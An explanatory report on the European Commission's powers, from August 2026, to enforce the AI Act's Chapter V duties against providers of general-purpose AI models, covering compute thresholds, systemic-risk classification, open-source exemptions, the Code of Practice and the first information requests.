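# The European Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI models from August 2026

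## What changed on 2 August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the means to enforce the Artificial Intelligence Act against developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It can now demand information from a company, evaluate its models, request corrective measures up to and including withdrawal from the market, and impose fines. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and the developers' duties under its Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. GPAI models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build them into many different products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples.

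### Models and AI systems

Chapter V covers models, while most of the Act covers AI systems. An AI system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants, and a model is one component of it. According to recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A developer that lets other companies send requests to its language model through a programming interface (an API) is therefore supplying a model, while the same developer's chatbot, with its text box and user accounts, is a system.

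The rules for GPAI models and the rules for AI systems usually both apply to AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the European Commission reasons that an agent typically contains at least one GPAI model and counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

EU policymakers at first meant to regulate only applications of AI, but they added the underlying models after the public launch of ChatGPT in 2022, as the journalist Luca Bertuzzi recounts in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*. The Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans some uses, classes others as high-risk, requires only disclosure for a third group and leaves the rest alone. This doesn't work for models with no particular use, so Chapter V sorts them by capability. Every provider of a GPAI model has basic duties, and providers of the most capable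 models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", have further ones. The usual test for systemic risk is the amount of computation used in training, though the Commission can also designate a model itself.

A "provider" is the company or body that develops a model, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free. Chapter V binds only providers. The Commission gives the example of an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the market, which has no duty to check whether the model complies. Under recital 97, a company that offers others a product built on its own model, such as a chatbot, has also placed the model on the market, even if it does not sell the model separately. It therefore owes the duties for the model as well as those for the system.

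### Why the Commission supervises models alone

National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, supervise most AI systems. For general-purpose AI models, Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V". In recital 162, the legislators gave the reason as making the best use of expertise and synergies at EU level. This makes sense because a developer sells much the same model in all 27 member states, and the people who can test it are scarce and expensive. Twenty-seven authorities would have had to compete for them, with each other and with the industry.

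The national record since then tends to support the choice. Member states had to name their authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, Marcelin found eight of the 27 contact points on the Commission's list. This count is a crude measure, since a country may have a working authority but be late in reporting it. But the legislators also complained of slow national preparations when they amended the Act in July 2026.

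National authorities may still ask the Commission to use its powers over a model where their own work requires it, for instance when they are examining a recruitment tool and need information about the underlying model. The split between models and systems is less clear than it was in 2024, because the July 2026 amendments gave the Commission supervision of certain AI systems, including most of those that providers build on their own models.

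The AI Office handles enforcement within the Commission and is not a separate legal body. Article 3(47) defines it as the Commission's "function" of helping to implement the rules and overseeing AI systems and models, and adds that every reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. The two names therefore refer to the same legal person, even when both appear in one article. Under Article 92, for example, the AI Office conducts an evaluation and the Commission requests the access needed for it. Article 88 requires the Commission to entrust the enforcement of Chapter V to the AI Office, but leaves the Commission free to organise its own services.

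A fine on a model provider is therefore a Commission decision, which the provider can challenge before the Court of Justice of the EU. The AI Office is also not legally independent of the Commission's political leadership, so it differs from the independent data protection authorities that readers may know.

### The duties the Commission can now enforce

Article 53 contains the basic duties of every provider of a GPAI model, and there are four main ones.

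The provider must write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The documentation covers how the provider trained and tested the model, along with the evaluation results. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

A provider of a general-purpose AI model must also give downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on the model, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations under the Act. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

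The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must identify and respect the opt-outs from text and data mining that rights holders make under a 2019 directive. The fourth duty is the only one that requires publication. The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

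Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they have published the weights (the numbers that training produces) and information on the model's architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary because, according to the Commission, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

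Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before they place a model on the market. This matters in practice because many of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The representative verifies that the provider has drawn up the documentation and met its other obligations, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers reasoned requests from the AI Office, which may write to it instead of to the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. This duty also has an exception for open-source models without systemic risk.

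For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures;
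- protect both the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 sets no numerical limit on risk and lists no required tests, so disputes under it will largely be about what was adequate. The meaning of "incident" is also open to argument. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to, for example, a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission applies the same list of harms to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where somebody steals a model's parameters or the model copies them out itself. The Commission's reading is sensible, because the duty would otherwise mean little, but no court has yet confirmed it.

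Much of the missing detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a formal European technical standard. Bertuzzi reports that most leading Western AI developers signed the Code, with Meta the notable exception. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Signing does not give a provider a legal presumption of compliance, because only a harmonised standard can do that.

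### A year of duties without powers

The gap between the two August dates comes from Article 113, which sets the Act's timetable. Chapter V applied from 2 August 2025, as did the chapter on penalties, except for Article 101, which covers fines for model providers. The articles on information requests, evaluations and corrective measures are in a different chapter, for which legislators set no early date, so they applied from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. In *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons corrected widespread reports that the investigatory powers would apply in full a year earlier.

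For twelve months, the Commission could not fine a provider that broke the rules, or even send it a formal request. It promised to regard signatories that had not yet implemented the whole Code as acting in good faith, and to help them implement the rest. But it expected providers to notify it of models with systemic risk "without any further delay". During the year, the AI Office received information from providers and held informal exchanges with them, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, about how they assess and reduce risk.

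The new powers have changed the bargaining position between the Commission and providers. A provider that gave evasive answers in June 2026 risked very little. Since August, the AI Office can follow an evasive answer with a formal request, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request or replies with misleading information. The Commission has played down the change, and its account may well be right about daily work. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes dialogue with providers as "a first tool of choice", with the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough, and adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August".

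Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules.

The Commission's powers over GPAI models began on schedule despite a late change to the Act. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Rules for systems in sensitive fields such as employment and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved to 2 August 2028. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and late preparations in the member states, neither of which affected the Commission's supervision of models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirmed that the August date for GPAI enforcement had not changed.

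The Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models 16 months before anybody can enforce the main rules on high-risk systems built on those models. Model providers must already give downstream companies the information they need to meet their own obligations, but most of those obligations do not yet apply to makers of high-risk systems.

### The powers, and the tools that feed them

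The new powers are in four articles. Article 91 covers information, Article 92 evaluations, Article 93 corrective measures and Article 101 fines. The Commission has set out the procedure for evaluations and fines in a separate act, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 (the Procedural Regulation).

| Power | Article | What the Commission may do |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | 91 | Demand a provider's documentation, and anything else it needs to assess compliance, by a deadline |
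| Evaluate a model | 92 | Test the model, itself or through independent experts, with access through an API or other means, including source code |
| Request measures | 93 | Call on a provider to comply, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission announced the start of enforcement in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It said the systemic risks that providers must address include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards. The transparency rules of Article 50 began to apply on the same day. They require chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and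 AI-generated content to carry marks or labels.

The announcement also introduced people and channels meant to help the AI Office decide what to investigate. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had just held its first meeting, supports the AI Office and the national authorities. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, became Lead Scientific Adviser, a role that includes model testing and evaluation. People who work with a provider can report possible violations in confidence through a whistleblower tool, and downstream providers can complain through a separate channel about the companies whose models they use.

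Members of the public have fewer ways to complain than people who work with a developer or build on its model. The general complaint tool is for infringements by providers of AI *systems* under the AI Office's supervision, and the Commission announced no equivalent for complaints about models. Someone outside those groups who thinks a developer's training summary is too vague can still write to the AI Office, but none of the new channels is meant for that complaint.

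## Which providers the powers cover

The Commission's new powers cover companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Companies whose models carry systemic risk also have heavier duties. Exceptions apply to some open-source models and, until August 2027, to older models.

The Act sets a numerical threshold only for systemic risk. The thresholds for the other tests come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them. The Commission does not seem to have revised them, since its website still carried the text of 18 July 2025 in May 2026.

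### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has "significant generality" and suits a wide range of tasks and downstream uses. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

Companies can't easily tell whether wording like this applies to them, and the European Commission decided that listing the qualifying tasks was not feasible. Instead, it chose a proxy called "training compute", which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or can turn a text prompt into images or video.

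The figure goes back to recital 98 of the Act, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Compute combines the two quantities. For a typical large language model, the guidelines give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in training. A model with one billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission worked through eight real models of roughly this size, which it did not name, and got results between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. Its consultation draft had suggested a threshold of 10^22, as the law firm Orrick (2025) noted. The Commission raised it because several of the smaller models behind the draft figure were the work of academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not think representative.

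The threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 operations, and the European Commission says the same of models that only compose music or sharpen images. A model below the threshold is general-purpose if it is broadly capable. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an earlier set of questions and answers from the Commission, says that a model can be general even if its developer tuned it to be particularly good at one task or domain. A language model specialised in programming would probably still qualify.

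### Who counts as the provider

The powers apply to providers regardless of where they are based. If a company commissions a model from a contractor and releases it, the company is the provider. If a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the developer, not the host, is the provider. For a consortium's model, the European Commission says the provider will usually be the coordinator, though this depends on the case.

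Placing on the market covers nearly every way of supplying a model, including through an API, a download, a cloud service, a copy on a customer's own machines, or a chatbot or mobile app that includes the model. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, but it can be free of charge. Recital 109 excludes people who develop models for non-professional or scientific research purposes. A university group that publishes its weights is therefore in a different position from a company that does so to attract customers, and some cases between the two will be hard to classify.

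A developer outside the EU can also become a provider through a customer. If it supplies a model to a company outside the EU, and that company sells a product containing the model in the EU, the European Commission treats the developer as the model's provider unless the developer has excluded EU distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the company that built the product becomes the provider. This is a risk for businesses that build on a model whose licence excludes the EU, because they would have to summarise training data they have probably never seen.

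### Companies that modify a model

Many companies fine-tune somebody else's model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The Act does not say when this makes them providers. The European Commission considers them providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again offers a compute test, under which the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

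If the modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the test instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the one-third test and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

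A modifier that counts as a provider has lighter duties than the original developer. Its documentation, copyright policy and training summary only need to cover the modification and the new data. A modifier of a systemic-risk model gets much less relief, because it must notify the Commission and take on the full safety and security duties for the modified model.

Compute is a reasonable proxy for a change in capability but a poor one for a change in risk. Someone with the weights of an open model can remove its safeguards using far less than a third of the original compute, and the Commission acknowledged in its earlier answers that openly released models make this easier. The Commission could still argue that the change in systemic risk was significant, since the one-third threshold is only indicative. But a modifier accused of removing safeguards would certainly quote the Commission's *General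 FAQ*, which tells developers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute.

The original provider remains responsible for smaller modifications. The Commission shifts duties to those who make large modifications because the original provider could not reasonably foresee those changes. This implies that a provider of a systemic-risk model should foresee ordinary fine-tuning and account for it in its own risk assessment.

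### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

Under Article 51, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. The AI Omnibus did not change this figure. The Commission must change it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technical progress makes that necessary.

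"Cumulative" matters here, because this calculation takes in more than the final training run. The European Commission generally wants providers to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exclusions:

| Counts towards 10^25 | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Testing and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
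| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Training the larger model from which the developer distils this one |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

Providers may estimate the total from the model's architecture, as in the formula above, or from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by running time, peak speed and average utilisation. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%.

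The most important exclusion is for distillation. A developer that trains a small model on a large model's outputs must count the compute used to generate those outputs, if they are private, but not the compute used to train the large model. It can therefore produce a strong model while staying below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

#### Notifying the Commission

Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". Because developers plan and reserve computing capacity well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run begins, and to notify within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. In the notification, the provider gives the amount of compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at that figure. A provider whose estimate is below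 the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's development, including after release.

The legal text leaves some doubt about models trained with less than 10^25 operations. Strictly, a model is in the systemic-risk class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and the compute figure only creates a presumption that it does. The provider of an unusually efficient model that matched the most capable models with 8 × 10^24 operations would then have to notify the Commission. However, the Commission has said that it does not expect providers of models below the threshold to notify it or comply with the safety and security duties unless it has designated the model. This gives providers a clear threshold, but the AI Office has to find the efficient models itself.

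#### Contesting the classification

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue, when it notifies the European Commission, that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will assess whether its arguments are strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission wants benchmark results, or forecast results if training is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the architecture, number of parameters and training techniques.

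A provider's best argument that its model does not present systemic risk is that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability, and it will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations used in training. The argument for a model slightly above the threshold therefore gets stronger each year as the leading models improve. Providers cannot argue from safeguards, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model with good mitigations still presents systemic risk. It treats the mitigations as part of the provider's compliance work.

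Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties. They apply from the moment the model meets the condition and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. Even after an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

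#### Designation

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning from the scientific panel, called a qualified alert. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the number of users and the model's access to tools. Designation is the obvious way to cover distilled or unusually efficient models, as well as weaker models that a very large number of people use.

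A designated provider has the additional duties from the moment it learns of the decision. After six months it can ask for a reassessment, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission maintains its decision, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The European Commission can separately designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notification. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may also fine the provider for the missing notification. Under Article 52, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

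### Where the open-source exemption stops

Many models with downloadable weights do not qualify for the open-source exemption, because the European Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, or if it requires companies to buy a separate licence once they pass a certain number of users. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

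The provider also may not charge for the model indirectly. It loses the exemption if the model is available only on its own paid platform, or on a free one that carries paid advertising. The same generally applies if it requires users to hand over personal data, unless it processes the data solely for the model's security. The provider may sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the open model stays usable without them.

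The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, however open their licence. In its earlier answers, the Commission explained that some safety measures become harder to apply once a developer has released the weights, so the developer may need to assess and reduce the risks before release.

### Older models and their new versions

The August 2027 deadline in Article 111(3) applies only to models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, so a model launched before then only in the United States would not qualify. The European Commission does not require providers to retrain old models, or make the models unlearn data, where this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify these cases in their copyright policy and training summary.

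Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that builds its general abilities. Everything the same provider does to the model afterwards counts as part of the same model, whether before or after release and whatever name the provider sells it under. The European Commission itself concludes that the transition may therefore still cover a "release" happening now.

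A developer that finished pre-training a model in early 2025 and put the first version on the EU market that June could therefore launch a much improved version under a new name in December 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission chose this reading for legal certainty, because it could not find a good boundary between a minor update and a new model. That is a fair reason, but the result is generous, because further training can add a good deal of capability and the guidelines extend the transition to the old model's "entire lifecycle". On a literal reading, the transition would apply even if further training took the model past 10^25 operations.

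Outsiders often won't be able to tell which products benefit, because developers rarely publish which pre-training run a product comes from. The Commission concedes that determining this may require non-public technical details. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to determine each model's position separately and document the basis for their analysis. The problem will shrink as developers move to newer pre-training runs, and it will end in August 2027.

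This benefit does not extend to other companies that modify an old model. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) concluded that the rules seem to apply immediately to a third party that has significantly changed such a model since 2 August 2025, though only for the modified model, and expected questions about how this would work in practice. Under this reading, the original developer may heavily improve an old model and wait until 2027 to comply, while an outside company doing comparable work has to comply immediately.

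### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies and organisations as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and several smaller European developers. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) had reported 26 early signatories.

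xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, on the eve of enforcement, that Meta had not signed. Meta was still missing from the September list, as were the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

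A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties as one that does, but must prove compliance in another way. The European Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may treat their doing so as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Non-signatories must report the measures they have taken and explain why these are adequate, for instance by comparing them point by point with the Code. They may also receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* tells non-signatories to file their reports through EU SEND, the secure platform that providers also use for systemic-risk notifications and incident reports.

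Signing the Code would bring little benefit to some Chinese developers. If a model is genuinely open-source and trained with less than 10^25 operations, its provider needs only a copyright policy and a training summary, and most of the Code concerns other duties. A non-signatory with a systemic-risk model, however, has to do considerably more than a signatory to explain how it complies.

### Four invented companies

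Suppose a laboratory in California plans to train a language model on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and expects to use 40% of that speed on average. The cluster then performs 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches 10^26 operations after about 58 days. It would pass the 10^25 threshold on the sixth day, but the duty to notify comes earlier, because the laboratory knows from its plan that the model will cross the threshold. The laboratory intends to sell access in the EU through an API, so it will be a provider there and needs an EU representative before launch. It could contest the classification, but it would have a weak case because the model uses ten times the threshold compute. The pre-training run is new, so the 2027 transition does not apply. Once the model is on the EU market, the laboratory has every duty in Chapter V, whether or not it has signed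 the Code.

A hypothetical Chinese company trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens and puts the weights on a public repository that Europeans can use. By the Commission's formula, training took 6 × 10^24 operations. The model is general-purpose, and the company is its provider even though it has no office in the EU and charges nothing, assuming that the release is part of its business. If the licence is fully open, the company needs only a copyright policy and a published training summary. If the licence requires companies with many users to pay, the provider must also meet the documentation duties and appoint a representative. The provider then uses another 5 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning and private synthetic data for the next version. The Commission regards this as the same model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the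 Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed 10^25 operations, and it loses the open-source exemption entirely.

A firm in Lyon fine-tunes the first version of that model on two billion tokens of legal text. This takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, or 0.01% of the original compute. The threshold for becoming a model provider is one third of the original compute, which would be 2 × 10^24 operations, or nearly seven trillion tokens. The firm is therefore not a model provider, and the Commission has nothing to enforce against it under Chapter V. Its product is still an AI system, with whatever duties apply to its use. If the firm could neither find nor estimate the original compute, its threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10^22 operations, which is 60 times lower. The firm would still be below it, but a company planning heavier modifications has good reason to ask for the original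 figure first.

The last company is a travel agency that sends customers' questions to a model through an API and shows the answers on its website. It writes instructions for the model and gives it access to hotel listings. Neither changes the model itself, so the agency is not its provider. If the agency later orders fine-tuning through the same API, who counts as the modifier will depend on the circumstances. The European Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, and the developer normally keeps the weights when a model is offered through an API.

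## Demanding information, and the first requests of August 2026

The Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and answer questions. By early December 2026, this was apparently the only one of its new powers over models that it had used. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about a model and its training.

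### How a concern reaches the AI Office

Under Article 89, the AI Office may take the actions it needs to monitor providers, including checking whether signatories of the Code of Practice follow it. Providers supply much of the information. They notify the Commission of models with systemic risk and report serious incidents, and signatories of the Code's safety and security chapter also submit a report on each such model. The AI Office can check compliance with some other duties without the provider's help, such as whether a company has published its training summary.

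Article 89 also lets downstream providers complain about the company whose model they use. A complaint must give a contact point at that company, describe the facts, and say which provisions the complainant thinks the company broke and why. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists technical documentation, copyright policy and cybersecurity among the possible subjects. A typical complainant might be a software firm that can't meet its own obligations because the developer tells it too little about the model.

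A firm that complains about a provider it depends on takes a commercial risk. Under the Procedural Regulation (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, 2026), anyone who volunteers documents for fining proceedings agrees that the accused provider may get access to them. The Commission removes trade secrets from the copies the provider receives, but the provider's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the full file. The complainant can give its views before the Commission closes proceedings that began with its complaint, but it has no such right if the Commission never opens proceedings.

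People who work with a provider can use the whistleblower tool instead. Article 87 applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of infringements, which gives the people who make them legal protection against retaliation. However, the directive works through member states' national laws, and many of the people who build the most capable models work outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco who reports an employer to Brussels would probably have to rely on American law.

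The scientific panel can also issue warnings, through qualified alerts under Article 90. The Commission selected the panel's members for their technical knowledge, as Marcelin notes, whereas the Act's separate advisory forum brings together stakeholders from industry, civil society and academia. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

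The panel may send an alert only if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must set out the facts and its reasons. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use any of its powers to look into the matter, but it does not have to act. An alert may be useful mainly because it puts a reasoned warning from independent experts on file, which makes inaction harder to defend later.

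Article 90 is slightly inconsistent. The panel may warn of a concrete risk from any general-purpose model, but the list of what an alert must contain refers to the provider of a model "with systemic risk". The broader reading makes more sense, since the panel might be the first to notice a dangerous model that nobody has classified as having systemic risk.

Many concerns will probably come up first in technical compliance dialogues. The Act does not mention these dialogues, and providers answer voluntarily. The European Commission said before August that it would continue them and "if anything, intensify" them. The dialogues suit technical questions because engineers on both sides may need several conversations to establish what a test measured.

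### What Article 91 allows

Article 91 applies to all providers of general-purpose AI models, with or without systemic risk. The Commission may ask for the documentation that a provider had to draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The documentation should already exist, but the additional information can include answers written for the request, such as an account of which employees can copy a model's weights. A provider that thinks a question goes too far would have to argue that the answer is not necessary.

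The procedure has few steps:

1. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission sends a request. This is optional.
2. The Commission sends the request, on its own initiative or because the scientific panel has asked for information that it needs for its work. The panel must substantiate what it asks for, and access must be necessary and proportionate.
3. In the request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
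4. The provider or its representative must supply the information.

A structured dialogue may look much like a technical compliance dialogue to a provider, but it has a more definite legal effect. Under the Procedural Regulation, an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can fine a provider for past conduct, as does an information request. The Commission's list of actions with this effect does not include technical compliance dialogues, although the list is not exhaustive.

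When the European Commission requests information from a company, the people legally authorised to represent it must answer. Lawyers may answer on the company's behalf, but under the Commission's published text of Article 91, the company remains "fully responsible" for the answer. It can't escape a fine by blaming its law firm for a mistake.

Article 91 has no rule on confidential legal advice or on questions that would make a company admit to an infringement. EU competition law suggests some answers, because the Commission has sent companies information requests under it for decades. In competition cases, according to the law firm Orrick (2024), legal privilege covers a client's communications with external lawyers qualified in the EU. If the courts apply the same rule here, a Californian developer may have to hand over advice from its American lawyers or its own legal department. The Court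 of Justice held in *Orkem* (1989) that the Commission may demand facts and documents but may not force a company to confess. By that standard, the Commission could ask a developer which tests it ran before release, but could not ask why it broke the law by running too few.

The Commission has wider investigative powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, it can also question other businesses that are likely to have relevant information, interview people who consent, and inspect a company's premises. Article 91 lets it question only the provider, so a cloud company that rents out the chips or an outside laboratory that tested the model has no duty to answer.

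This leaves the AI Office dependent on what providers choose to record and how candidly they report it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called for the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and evaluation results. This capacity matters because the threat of a fine discourages lying only if the Commission has some chance of finding out, and for many technical claims it would have to evaluate the model itself.

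### Silence and false answers

The letters of August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The phrase comes from competition law, where the Commission can choose between a simple request and a request by formal decision. A company can leave a simple request unanswered without risking a fine, but if it answers, it must not mislead. If the Commission makes the request by decision, it can also fine the company for not answering, and the company can challenge the decision in court.

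The AI Act does not make this distinction. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with an Article 91 request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the maximum fine is the same for both. Before August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said that information requests "will become mandatory", as Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe.

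In practice, the Commission seems to have kept the two stages. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a new request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

| | If the company does not answer | If the answer is false or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law, simple request | No fine | Possible fine |
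| Competition law, request by decision | Possible fine | Possible fine |
| AI Act, by the wording of Article 101 | Possible fine | Possible fine |
| AI Act, as Euractiv describes the practice | A new request, then a possible fine | Possible fine |

The cautious approach has some support in the text. The legislators took much of Article 91 almost word for word from the 2003 regulation on competition procedure, including the warning that a request must contain. As in a simple competition request, the warning covers incorrect or misleading answers but not a failure to answer. A provider fined for ignoring its first request could object that the Commission had never warned it. I would not claim more than that, because Article 101 clearly makes failing to comply with a request an offence in its own right.

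A false answer is therefore riskier than silence in the short term, but a provider gains little by staying silent. It would risk a second letter and lose whatever goodwill it had built up in the dialogues. It is also unclear whether a provider could challenge a simple request in court. The Court of Justice reviews acts with binding legal effects, and a provider could reasonably argue that a letter has such effects if ignoring it can lead to a fine.

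Informal answers raise a similar doubt. The part of Article 101 on misleading information does not expressly refer to Article 91, so the Commission could try to fine a provider for misleading it in a technical compliance dialogue. The provider would reply that a penalty needs a clear legal basis, and that there is good reason for the warning Article 91 requires. The provider probably has the better argument, so the Commission has reason to put important questions in a formal request, even to a company it has been talking to for months.

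### Deadlines and live data

The Procedural Regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes. The first requests followed two weeks later. The regulation sets no minimum time for answering such requests, but a provider facing a possible fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings.

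Under Article 13 of the regulation, the Commission must consider all the interests concerned when it sets a deadline, in particular the right to be heard and the need to keep an investigation moving. It may grant an extension "where appropriate", but the provider must request it, with reasons, before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether the provider has substantiated those reasons and whether a delay could harm the investigation. A provider that needs three more weeks to collect security records from several data centres has a reasonable case, particularly if it sends the rest of its answer on time.

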